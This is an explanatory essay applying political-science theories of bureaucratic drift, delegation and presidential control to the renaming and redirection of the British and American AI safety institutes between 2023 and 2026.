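# Why government agencies change mission under new political leaders, and what this explains about the AI safety institutes

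## What an agency's mission is and how it can change

Government agencies usually outlast the politicians who direct them. When a new president or minister takes over, an agency may keep its offices, its legal basis and most of its staff and still turn to different work. Political scientists have studied such changes for decades, in regulators, police forces, armies and welfare offices. Two recent cases come from artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2023 the British and American governments each set up an AI Safety Institute, a small body whose technical staff test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. New governments took office in both countries within fifteen months, and in 2025 each removed the word "safety" from its institute's name. Whether the institutes' missions also changed depends partly on what one means by a mission.

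### Mandate and mission

An agency's mandate is the list of tasks that a statute, an order or a ministerial decision formally gives it. A mission is less tangible and depends on the agency's culture. In *Bureaucracy*, the best-known account of agency missions, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) argued that each agency builds a culture around its critical tasks, meaning a settled way of thinking about what its central work is and how its staff should deal with one another. An agency has a mission when its front-line staff and managers widely share and endorse that culture.

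The mandate influences this culture but does not determine it. Wilson's other influences included the situations staff face each day, their prior beliefs and experience, and pressure from interest groups. Two groups of officials could have the same written instruction to evaluate AI systems for national security risks. One group may see themselves as inspectors who ought to warn the public, while the other may see their job as helping domestic companies sell products that buyers can trust. Both would fulfil the mandate, but they would probably choose different tests and write different reports.

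By Wilson's definition, an agency can have a mandate but no mission if its staff never agree on what the work is for. It can also have several cultures that fit together badly. In *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, an essay on Wilson's legacy, Kettl (2012) recalls a case in which officials at each level worked within their own culture and breakdowns between those cultures led to disaster. Under a new leader, an agency's mandate can change quickly, but its mission changes only when the staff come to think differently about their work or different staff arrive.

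### Two kinds of drift

Much of the theory about redirecting agencies uses two terms from economics, "principal" and "agent". A principal is a person or body with authority over an agency, such as a president, a minister or a legislature. The agent is the agency or official to whom the principal delegates work. A client, for example, delegates to a lawyer because the lawyer knows more, and for the same reason has trouble checking what the lawyer does. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of federal rulemaking in the United States, describes the same trade-off for Congress. Lawmakers gain from the expertise of officials, but delegating authority allows those officials to choose policies that the lawmakers did not want. When an agency moves away from what its principals want, political scientists call it bureaucratic drift.

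Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in 1989 that the politicians who set up an agency face a second danger. They may lose office or change their minds, and their successors may want something else from the agency. Shepsle named this coalitional drift in 1992.

Rating a regulator's strictness from 0 to 10 shows the difference between bureaucratic and coalitional drift. Suppose the legislators who found the agency want a 7, but its staff prefer a 9. If the staff get their way, bureaucratic drift is 2 points. Then an election brings in a majority that wants a 3. If the staff follow their new instructions exactly, the agency moves to 3, which is what its current principals want but 4 points from what its founders wanted. All 4 points are coalitional drift. But if the staff stay at 7, exactly where the founders wanted them, the new majority sees a gap of 4 points and will probably call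 it disobedience. Whether the staff count as loyal depends on which principals their conduct is measured against.

Horn and Shepsle also saw that protecting an agency against one of the two dangers exposes it more to the other. Founders who fear their own officials will want yearly budgets, hearings and a director whom politicians can dismiss, but whoever wins the next election gains the same controls. Founders who fear their successors will want fixed terms, protected funding and a detailed statute, which give the officials more room to go their own way.

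Redirection by new leaders is coalitional drift, so an agency can change its mission by following orders. The American institute was renamed in 2025 through the ordinary chain of command. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2025) described the reform as one that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had announced "under the direction of President Trump". In Britain, the responsible cabinet minister gave the order. An explanation of at least the formal change should therefore start from the fact that officials followed instructions. Coalitional drift can also be extended to a case where nobody new takes office. When the American institute was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, Trump had been president for well over a year and a half, but the term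 he wanted agencies to use had changed.

### Conversion, and another meaning of "drift"

Coalitional drift describes what happens to an agency's principals. To describe what happens to the organization, James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguished four kinds of gradual institutional change in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). In displacement, new rules replace the old ones. In layering, reformers add new rules beside or on top of the old ones. In conversion, the rules or the organization stay in place, but people in power put them to new purposes. The fourth kind is drift, which Mahoney and Thelen use in a different sense from coalitional drift.

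Mahoney and Thelen expected conversion when the defenders of the existing arrangement have little power to block a change and the rules leave a lot of room for interpretation. An agency that a minister created by announcement, with a broadly worded task, meets both conditions. New leaders need no vote in the legislature to change its mission, and they can often keep the wording of the task while reading it differently. Converting the agency instead of abolishing it also lets them keep the trained staff, contacts and working agreements, which would take time to rebuild.

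Mahoney and Thelen use "drift" to mean that rules stay the same while circumstances change, so that the rules come to have different effects. It has little to do with disobedient officials or new majorities. For example, if developers began to use their strongest AI models inside the company for months without releasing them, an instruction to test models before public release would cover less and less of the risk, even though its wording had not changed. Callander and Krehbiel conclude from a mathematical model of this kind of drift that political institutions could in principle neutralize it completely but rarely do so in equilibrium, because the winning coalition of legislators uses its control of the agenda to extract gains from the losing one. In their theory, delegation to an agency with some autonomy helps, according to an abstract for a Caltech seminar in political economy. But officials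 who are free to keep a policy up to date are also free to depart from what their principals want, which is another kind of drift. Below, "drift" without an adjective never has Mahoney and Thelen's meaning.

### How a change of mission becomes visible

Outsiders cannot directly observe what an agency's staff share and endorse. They have to infer it from signs, and different people control each sign.

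| Sign | Who can change it | What it can fail to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Name | President or minister, by announcement | Anything about the daily work |
| Stated tasks | President or minister; the legislature, by statute | Which tasks get the staff's time |
| Budget | Mainly the legislature, usually year by year | What the money buys |
| Staff | Managers who hire and dismiss; employees who leave | What those who remain believe |
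| Published work | Managers who approve its release | Work that stays internal |
| Reporting line | President or minister, sometimes informally | Whether the new superiors want anything different |

Because different people hold the controls, and the controls work at different speeds, the signs often conflict. Names are the easiest to change, so they are the weakest evidence. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order applies only to non-statutory documents and keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's old topic page on AI under a new title. NIST updated the page the day after the order, and it still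 lists the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Giella also found "AI" in half of the twelve project names in a Department of Energy announcement of Super Intelligence awards. Organization theorists use the term "decoupling" for the extreme case, in which leaders change a name or a stated purpose and the daily work goes on as before.

The American body's stated tasks hardly changed with its latest name either. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, reproduced the task list that the Commerce Department issued in June 2025. The current list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, matches it nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Even the 2025 renaming looked mild to some people. A few days beforehand, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*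 (2025) reported a planned name that kept the word "safety" and an early draft announcement that left the responsibilities largely unchanged. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, relayed a statement welcoming the continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name. In Wilson's terms, that was a judgment about the mandate, which was all anyone could learn from a press release.

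A minister can also announce continuity and change together. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the work of the British institute "won't change". The same press release announced a new criminal misuse team at the institute and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. These statements may be consistent if the staff had done little work on bias before, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the release that it had focused on security from the start. Checking this would require evidence of how the staff spent their time before and after the announcement.

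An agency's budget is better evidence of how much it can do than of what it does. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put the American body's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online wiki and so a weak source, gives the same figure for the initial budget. If that is right, the budget stayed the same through two name changes.

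The American body's published work and reporting line give different evidence about its mission than its name and task list do. According to ABC News, it had stopped publishing its research by the time of the November report, and members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems no longer appeared. However, NIST's December news list includes a draft on evaluation methods, issued under the body's newest name and open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The body therefore still appears to be producing guidance, though it may no longer be publishing test results on particular models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its connection to the White House was informal, so an organization chart would not show it.

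Staffing is the sign most closely tied to mission in Wilson's sense, because the staff hold the culture, but it is also hard to interpret. People may leave because they reject a new direction, or only because a company offered them more money. Those who stay may have adopted the new purpose, or may be doing the old work under a new name. Several signs that change together over a year or more are much better evidence than any one of them.

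### The two bodies and their names

The American body ("the US center") writes guidelines, signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates their models, with an emphasis on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (May 2026) reported agreements with five developers (Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) that let the government evaluate models before release. The British body ("the UK institute") studies how people could use AI for weapons, cyberattacks and crime, tests advanced models, and gives policymakers evidence.

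Neither body can license a model or ban one. In May 2025, Lutnick described a place where companies could have a model checked and said "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Trump took the same position in a June 2026 order on cooperation with AI developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* opens by refusing to stifle innovation through burdensome regulation. Morrison Foerster's legal summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, notes an express provision that nothing in the framework authorizes mandatory licensing, permitting or preclearance of models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He objects that the administration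 had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. His complaint concerns pressure from the administration as a whole, and the US center's own list of tasks includes no power to refuse a release.

- **November 2023:** The British government founds the AI Safety Institute. The US Commerce Department founds the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST.
- **14 February 2025:** Kyle renames the British body the AI Security Institute, the name it still has.
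- **3 June 2025:** Lutnick renames the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stays inside NIST.
- **Autumn 2026:** After Trump's order of 29 September, the American body becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

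## How principals control agencies: the delegation model

Economists developed a model of how a principal can get good work from an agent it cannot fully observe, and political scientists borrowed it to study government. Delegation saves the principal time and gives it an expert's help, but the expert's private knowledge creates problems. In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Magazinnik (2020) sorts these problems by when they arise. Moral hazard arises after the agreement, as when an insured driver starts driving recklessly or an official with a secure post stops trying. Adverse selection arises before it, as when smokers sign up for health insurance or people with extreme views apply to an agency.

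The staff of an AI testing body have plenty of this private knowledge. They know how hard they tried to make a model misbehave, which results were shaky and what another month of testing might have found. The minister probably sees a summary. A principal without this knowledge can choose agents who share its goals, monitor them, or reward and punish them. In government the rewards and punishments are rarely financial. Gailmard (2009) points out in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* that administrators work hard to avoid being publicly embarrassed by a congressional committee, partly because the embarrassment makes their subordinates harder to manage.

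### A worked illustration

The numbers here are invented and serve only as an illustration. Take the 0-to-10 scale of strictness again. The officials would ideally set policy at a, and their principal wants P. They choose the policy x that makes this sum as small as possible:

(x − a)² + λ(x − P)²

The first term is the officials' own dissatisfaction with x. The second is the principal's, multiplied by λ (lambda), the weight that officials put on the principal's wishes. Close monitoring and believable threats both raise λ. The sum is smallest where its derivative, 2(x − a) + 2λ(x − P), equals zero, which gives

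x = (a + λP) / (1 + λ)

Policy therefore ends up at a weighted average of what the officials want and what the principal wants.

| Case | a | P | λ | Policy x | Distance from P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak oversight | 7.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Strong oversight | 7.5 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| New staff, weak oversight | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.67 | 0.67 |

The distance from P is always (a − P)/(1 + λ). New staff reduce a − P, the disagreement between officials and principal, while oversight divides it by 1 + λ. To get the old staff down to 3.67 by oversight alone, the principal would have to raise λ to 5.75, more than eleven times the weak level, and keep it there.

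The same formula shows what happens when the principal changes. Suppose the agency's founders wanted a 7, and under weak oversight the officials settled at 7.33, close enough that nobody complained. Then an election brings in a principal who wants a 3, and the officials move to 6.0. They have moved 1.33 points, a third of the 4-point gap between the old principal and the new one. Under strong oversight they would have moved four fifths of the gap. In general the share is λ/(1 + λ). The formula compares where officials settle under each principal and has no time variable, so it can predict how far an agency moves but not how fast.

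### Patrols, alarms and threats

Raising λ takes effort from the principal. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways Congress can monitor agencies. In a "police patrol", as Magazinnik summarizes their argument, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. With a "fire alarm", legislators give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, then wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to prefer fire alarms, because others then do the monitoring and legislators' attention goes to the problems constituents care about. They concluded that an agency may be highly accountable to Congress even if Congress seems to ignore it.

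An alarm is useful only if somebody responds to it. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, warned in 1989 that officials will disregard complaints unless their overseers can undo the decision or punish it. Hall and Miler (2008) similarly argued that formal controls sometimes work only if individual legislators step in after the fact. There is evidence that they do. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars had assumed, and Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concluded that oversight significantly affects what agencies do.

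Outsiders also need evidence of a problem before they can raise an alarm. If a food inspectorate neglects its work, people will sooner or later fall ill and complain. If an AI testing body runs fewer or weaker tests, the developers will know, but few others will unless the body publishes its results. The US center had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, which removes much of the evidence outsiders would need. That leaves the companies whose models it tests best placed to complain, and they are more likely to object to too much testing than to too little.

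Tighter control does not always produce better work for the principal. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) describes cases in which a rational but poorly informed principal rewards the wrong actions, so tying rewards more closely to conduct makes the results worse. If a minister praised an agency for every reassuring test result, the agency would soon choose tests that were more likely to reassure.

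Dismissal is the most severe sanction, but the threat of it can weaken the incentive it is meant to strengthen. Alexander and Holloway (2026), in *Fire At Will*, model an administration that inherits officials of both parties and values both successful projects and having its own partisans in office. Under "at-will" rules it may dismiss anyone. Under "just-cause" rules it needs hard evidence that the official shirked. Under at-will rules, an official from the other party who expects to lose the job however the project turns out has no reason to work hard. The more such officials an administration inherits, the better just-cause rules perform by comparison. In the illustration, fear of dismissal raises λ only if obeying would save the official's job.

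### Procedures as a way to bind successors

Monitoring and punishment come after an agency has acted, when it may be too late to restore the original policy. McCubbins and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical three-member legislature in which one member controls which bills come to a vote. She passes a bill with the support of one colleague, but the agency carries out a different policy. When she proposes a correction, the members compare it with what the agency is now doing instead of with the old law, and the best bill she can pass is one that the other colleague supports. This new bargain leaves her and her first partner worse off than the original would have. They cannot restore their agreement even though they noticed the agency's disobedience at once.

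McCubbins, Noll and Weingast had argued in 1987 that legislators therefore build control into an agency's procedures beforehand. One way is to assign the burden of proof. A drug company must prove its product safe before selling it, whereas a regulator must prove most industrial chemicals dangerous to keep them off the market, and the two rules favour different groups. Another way is to slow the agency down. An agency that must announce a proposal, take comments, hold hearings and answer objections cannot surprise anyone, and the coalition behind the law has time to act. In the 1989 article, the three scholars expected well-designed procedures to reproduce the balance of interests that existed when the law passed, to "stack the deck" for the groups it was meant to help, and to keep the agency in step with those groups as their wishes change. They called this last property an autopilot.

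The evidence on deck-stacking is mixed. When Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, changed how it paid doctors, officials had to invite public comments. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* reports that the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose income than to those the reform was meant to benefit. Officials can also use procedures for their own ends. Magazinnik cites Rachel Potter's argument that agencies move first and can limit their own discretion in ways that suit them. Her example is the Affordable Care Act, which ran to more than 2,400 pages but did not settle whether insurers must cover contraception without charge. The Department of Health and Human Services settled that by rule.

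Neither AI institute had much of this protection when its new principals arrived, so the 1989 argument mainly explains what they lacked. Because no statute had created the institutes and they issued no binding rules, new principals could rewrite their tasks without the comment periods and hearings that slow down a regulator.

### Allies and experts

Instead of watching an agent closely, a principal can delegate to the agent whose goals are closest to its own. Political scientists call this the ally principle. It always holds in the worked illustration, because moving *a* toward *P* brings policy closer to *P* whatever the value of λ. But Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, complained that few models of delegation had moved beyond a core set of assumptions, which made it hard to tell how much those assumptions mattered. Hammond, Glazer and Bendor (2001), in *Theories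 of Delegation*, had already treated the ally principle as one that rational principals follow only under some conditions.

Later formal models have found exceptions to the principle. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* replaces the single agent with an organization whose members want different things, and finds that hierarchy alone is enough to undercut the principle. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, find that it can fail for small differences in the agent's bias when the number of possible states of the world is finite. So a new minister who appoints a like-minded director can't be sure the whole agency will follow.

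The exception that matters most for technical agencies concerns expertise. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked why anyone would take the trouble to become an expert in government. In their model the result of a policy depends partly on circumstances that an official can learn about only at a cost, c. Private employers pay w and the government pays less, r. "Slackers" care only about pay, so they learn nothing and leave when they can. "Zealots" care about policy. The legislature cannot pay them more for expertise, but it can offer discretion, meaning room to bend policy toward their own views. A zealot who has become an expert will stay if

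G ≥ (w − r) + qc

where G is how much better policy looks to the zealot when he runs it with that extra room than when an untrained newcomer runs it, and q is the chance that a successor would also be a zealot. The last term is there because an expert who expects a committed successor can take the higher salary and still get much of the policy he wants.

In this model, only two outcomes are stable. Either officials come and go without learning much, or the agency has experts who hold strong views and act on them. The legislature would most like experts with no views of their own, known as neutral competence, but people without views have no reason to become experts. Job security encourages officials to learn, because they have longer to use what they learn. The conclusion weakens if officials and legislators want the same thing, and Gailmard and Patty limit it to skills that are worth more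 inside government than outside. Companies will also pay for the skills needed to test advanced AI models, so an institute can recruit experts it did not have to train. Keeping them is harder, because companies pay them well and discretion is one of the few things the government can offer instead. If a new principal takes that discretion away, the model predicts that experts who disagree with that principal will leave first.

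A principal who replaces experts with allies therefore gives up some accuracy, which the table above leaves out. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the new staff who aim for 3.67 know so little that they miss by 3 points, equally often in each direction. They end up at 6.67 or 0.67, on average 3 points from the principal's preferred 3. The old experts under weak oversight were also 3 points away, at 6.0. If the new staff's errors are any larger, the principal would do better keeping the experts it disagreed with.

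### Tests of political control

The best-known early test concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) compared the view that agencies go their own way with the view that Congress controls them. The FTC looked like a clear case of an agency going its own way. In the 1970s it had pursued oil companies, cereal makers, undertakers and advertising aimed at children, and in 1979 an angry Congress held hearings and began to cut back its powers. Few people had noticed much oversight before then, but Weingast and Moran pointed out in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that an agency that complies because it fears punishment will also face few hearings.

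Weingast and Moran therefore looked at the commission's caseload. They measured the views of the senators on its oversight subcommittee using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. These ratings predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of cases fell under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses. After the 1976 election, nearly all of the subcommittee's members changed. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while that of the full Senate fell from 46 to 38. Weingast and Moran concluded that the commission had been obeying its old overseers and that the new ones punished it for doing so. In the previous section's terms, politicians presented coalitional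 drift as bureaucratic drift.

The caseload figures are good evidence that the subcommittee and the commission moved together, but weaker evidence about which moved the other. In a 1987 critique of what he called the theory of congressional dominance, Terry Moe objected that it did not adequately explain how Congress exercised control and that it neglected the president and the agency itself. The consumer movement of those years could have changed the views of senators, presidents and FTC lawyers at the same time, which would produce the same correlation. The caseload estimates also stop in 1976, just before the sharpest change. What followed fits a slower kind of control, because the commission had many cases under way and could not drop them at once, and its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had been the Senate Commerce Committee's chief of staff under the old leadership.

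The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a harder case for the theory. *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (Wood, 1988) tracked how vigorously the agency enforced air pollution rules from 1977 to 1985 and used statistical models to identify shifts under President Reagan, who wanted less regulation. It found that elected politicians had limited influence when the agency had ample resources and the zeal to use them. Enforcement could even move in the opposite direction from the one a model of hierarchy predicts. In the formula above, if P falls and a stays the same, x must fall or stay the same. For x to rise, the officials' own preferences must change, perhaps because the new leadership provoked them.

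Three years later Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan years. All seven responded to political pressure, and appointments had more effect than budgets, legislation, signals from Congress or reorganizations. That ranking is consistent with the illustration, where changing who does the work achieved more than monitoring them more closely, though a new agency head replaces only one person, not the staff. The two studies can both be right if politicians usually get their way but not everywhere. That left the question of what makes control easier or harder. *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control* reports little progress on it, probably because an answer needs data on many features of many organizations.

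### Several principals

Most agencies answer to more than one principal, and when these disagree, officials have more freedom to set policy themselves. Suppose the House of Representatives is at 3 on the scale, the Senate at 5 and the president at 8, and a law sets policy at 5. Officials then move policy to 7. The House and Senate want to move it back, but the president vetoes their bill because policy is now 1 point from what he wants instead of 3. McCubbins and colleagues show that officials are safe from new legislation wherever any change would leave at least one veto-holder worse off, which in this example is anywhere from 3 to 8. If an election brings all three to 3, only a policy of 3 is safe.

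The president has an advantage over Congress in controlling agencies because he can dismiss agency heads and issue orders without its approval. If he changes what an agency does, he can also veto a bill that would reverse the change. A Commerce Secretary could therefore redirect the US center with a press release, but legislators who wanted to restore the old version would need a bill that the president would sign or a majority large enough to override his veto. A British minister usually faces even fewer obstacles because the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons.

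Control can weaken even when the principals agree. In Gailmard's model, two legislative committees both benefit from an agency's project. They can see its total cost but not whether waste or bad luck made it expensive. Either can pay for an audit, and both see the findings. If an audit costs 6 and is worth 4 to each committee, they would gain by ordering one together, but neither will pay for it alone. Better auditing methods can make this problem worse, because each committee then has more reason to wait for the other. The exception is when a committee gets a separate benefit from doing the oversight itself, such as news coverage for a crusade against waste.

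### Preferences and changes of mind

The model takes the ideal points of the officials and the principal as given. The political scientist James March remarked that scholars knew more about abstract principals and agents than about real politicians and bureaucrats. *What Motivates Bureaucrats* (Golden 2000) quotes him at the start of a chapter that asks the reader to imagine a career EPA official whose new president cares less about pollution. Such an official may have absorbed a view of the job from colleagues over twenty years, and the model does not explain how that happened.

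An agency's views depend partly on self-selection. In Gailmard and Patty's model, they depend on who finds it worthwhile to stay. Forand, Ujhelyi and Ting (2022) model the earlier decision to enter public service, which citizens make while anticipating the policies they may have to carry out. They show that partisan bureaucracies can develop this way even under modern civil service rules. If so, a and P are not independent, because a new principal who announces a different purpose changes who applies next year, even if he dismisses nobody.

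The model also doesn't explain why a principal who stays in office would change course. Between 2025 and 2026 the American administration went from playing down AI safety to expanding the testing of advanced models, under the same president. The delegation model can describe this change only as a new value for P. Gailmard and Patty's version helps by distinguishing the policy a principal orders from the outcome it wants. Because the outcome also depends on circumstances, a principal with fixed goals will give different orders when it learns that circumstances aren't what it had supposed. A president who had always wanted American companies to lead without a disaster might ask for little testing while he thought AI models were harmless, and for more once he had seen what they could do. He might instead have changed his goals, or yielded to voters or companies that had changed theirs. The orders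 would look the same in each case, so distinguishing these explanations requires evidence about what the president and his advisers learned and who was pressing them.

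## Appointments, budgets and White House control

In the delegation model, a principal can watch its officials more closely or replace them. An American president can do both in several ways, most of which need no vote in Congress. Political scientists call the use of these methods the administrative strategy, an attempt to change policy through management instead of legislation. Richard Nathan, who had held senior posts under President Nixon, described it in *The Plot That Failed* (1975) and again in *The Administrative Presidency* (1983), which also covered President Reagan. Presidents had trouble directing the government before Nixon. Nathan (1976), in *The "Administrative Presidency"*, recalled that President Kennedy reportedly told a caller that he agreed with him but did not know whether the government would.

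### From Nixon to a general theory

Nixon began in 1969 with a conventional cabinet of party figures, two of whom he had reportedly never met before the election. Statecraft's *What Trump Can Learn From Nixon*, a review of Nathan's 1975 book, describes how the secretaries came to identify with their departments, which Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman called going off to "marry the natives". Nixon responded by building up a White House staff that dealt directly with officials well below the secretaries. Career officials then gained their own contacts in the White House, the secretaries united against the president's staff, and the administration several times announced policies and then reversed them.

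For his second term, Nixon instead put trusted aides with no national reputation in direct charge of the departments, but the Watergate scandal ended the experiment within months. Nathan concluded that a president must choose between governing through loyal secretaries and governing from the White House, because White House staff who keep overruling a secretary destroy the authority the secretary needs.

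In "The Politicized Presidency" (1985), Terry Moe argued that any modern president would be drawn to politicization and centralization. Politicization means raising the number or influence of loyal appointees inside agencies, and centralization means moving decisions to the president's own staff. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency*, summarizes Moe as arguing that presidents try to control the whole government because the public holds them accountable for its performance. Moe doubted that career employees would respond to presidential direction. He expected Democrats and Republicans to behave the same way because the incentive comes from the office of president.

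### Which agencies get more appointees

Moe's theory implies that presidents send appointees where they most need control. David Lewis's book *The Politics of Presidential Appointments* (2008) added patronage as a second motive. A president owes jobs to people who worked on the campaign, who want posts that suit their experience and help their careers in the party. Presidents who want control have reason to put more appointees in agencies whose views differ from their own, but patronage is a reason to put more in agencies the party already likes.

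Lewis found that between 2000, President Clinton's last year, and 2004, the last year of George W. Bush's first term, appointees' share of managers rose by about 6 percentage points in agencies that experts rated as liberal, 2 in conservative ones and 1 in moderate ones. The rise in liberal agencies fits the control motive. The share also rose more in conservative agencies than in moderate ones. Lewis took this as a sign of patronage, since Republican job-seekers fit more easily into departments such as Defense, Treasury and Commerce (the US center's parent department).

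The evidence for patronage is weaker than the evidence for control. A gap of one percentage point is small, and the order reverses when measured by number of appointees, with moderate agencies gaining an average of 0.8 and conservative ones 0.3. The breakdown by type of appointee supports Lewis better. Senate-confirmed appointees, who matter most for policy, increased most in liberal agencies and declined in conservative ones. Schedule C appointees, who are junior and need no Senate vote, increased about equally in both.

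Adding appointees is less likely to increase control of an agency when the jobs are given as patronage. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had two to three times as many appointees as other agencies of its size, and Lewis cites reviews that found this made it less responsive and harder to control.

### The levers and their limits

Speed in this table means the time until an agency's work can change. Finding out whether the change was lawful usually takes much longer.

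| Lever | What it changes | Speed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Instructions to agencies and rules for their staff | Days or weeks | Courts; Congress by statute; the next president |
| Appointed or acting head | Who makes the agency's decisions | A day to dismiss or install an acting head; often months for a confirmed one | The Senate, for confirmed posts; courts |
| Budget request | How much money Congress considers | Up to a year or more | Congress |
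| Withheld funds | Whether the agency can spend what Congress gave it | At once | Courts; Congress |
| Hiring freeze or layoffs | The number and mix of staff | At once for a freeze; weeks or months for layoffs | Courts; the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears employees' appeals |
| Reorganization | Where the work is done, or whether anyone does it | Weeks or months | Courts; Congress |
| White House review | Which decisions an agency can make alone | As soon as staff are in place | Mainly Congress, by statute or by refusing money |

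A president can issue an executive order quickly because it doesn't need the public comment period that an agency regulation does. Wagner (2026), in *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*, reports that Trump signed an order in June 2026 that affected about 8,000 federal posts, and that agencies had one week to carry it out. A successor can revoke an order just as quickly, so orders are better suited to getting results during a president's own term than to making changes that last.

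Replacing an agency's head is also quick, and appointments were the most effective tool in Wood and Waterman's study. The president can avoid waiting for the Senate by naming an acting head, although the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 generally limits acting heads to 210 days, or longer at the start of a presidency. Dismissing a member of a commission, though, may only stop its work. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act, after Trump removed a member in 2025. That may suit a president who wants a commission to do less, but getting it to do something new requires finding replacements.

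Budget requests need approval from Congress, so Nixon turned to withholding money it had already approved. Earlier presidents had used this power, called impoundment, mostly to delay building projects. According to Statecraft, Nixon used it in his budget for fiscal year 1974 to shrink or sometimes eliminate programs. Congress restricted the practice in the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A president can still gain from withholding money when he expects to lose the resulting lawsuit, because the fiscal year may end before the courts finish.

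Layoffs remove many of an agency's staff at once but give leaders little control over whom they lose. On 14 February 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, told agencies to dismiss their probationary employees, about 200,000 people who were in the first year or two of a post and had few protections. The administration chose these people because they were easy to dismiss, which has little to do with whether it needed their work. Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding?* (2025) reports that one federal judge ruled that OPM had no authority to dismiss other agencies' staff, and another ordered the reinstatement of 24,000 people. The Agriculture Department dismissed people working on bird flu while egg prices were high, then hurried to rehire them after Republican members of Congress complained.

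Reorganization can end an agency's work even when the law behind it stays in force. In 1973 Nixon sent an aide, Howard Phillips, to abolish the Office of Economic Opportunity, on the argument that Congress did not need to review the move because the agency was within the president's own office. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID) by dismissing its staff and cutting off their computers. Moving an agency is harder to control than closing one. When the Agriculture Department planned to move staff out of Washington, so many refused or took early departure offers that it had to bring back retired employees, according to Brookings. In October 2026 a judge blocked the department from relocating about 2,600 employees while a lawsuit proceeds (Heckman, 2026, *A judge just put USDA's employee relocation plans on ice*).

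White House review fails mainly because central staff have too much to review. Robert Wood, President Johnson's housing secretary, warned that when central staff take over operations, minor problems keep top officials from dealing with major ones. The same happens when a department's head insists on approving too much. Lutnick required his own approval for Commerce Department contracts above $100,000, and the department's ocean and weather agency reportedly could not function while 200 contracts waited. Reuters reported in October 2026 that officials at the US center were due to move to the White House. A body that small gives central staff much less to review.

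### Unitary executive theory and the federal workforce

Trump ended his first term frustrated by opposition within his government. *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System* (Lewis, 2026) describes how Trump's allies used the next four years to prepare a more assertive legal approach. That approach rests on unitary executive theory, which conservative lawyers developed mainly in the 1980s from a difference in the Constitution's wording. Article I gives Congress the legislative powers "herein granted", while Article II vests "the executive power" in a president without that qualification. Supporters infer that the president holds all executive power, apart from a few exceptions in the text, and that Congress therefore cannot stop the president from dismissing officials who exercise it. Critics point out that the Constitution also requires the president to execute the laws faithfully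 and allows Congress to make the laws needed to carry out federal powers.

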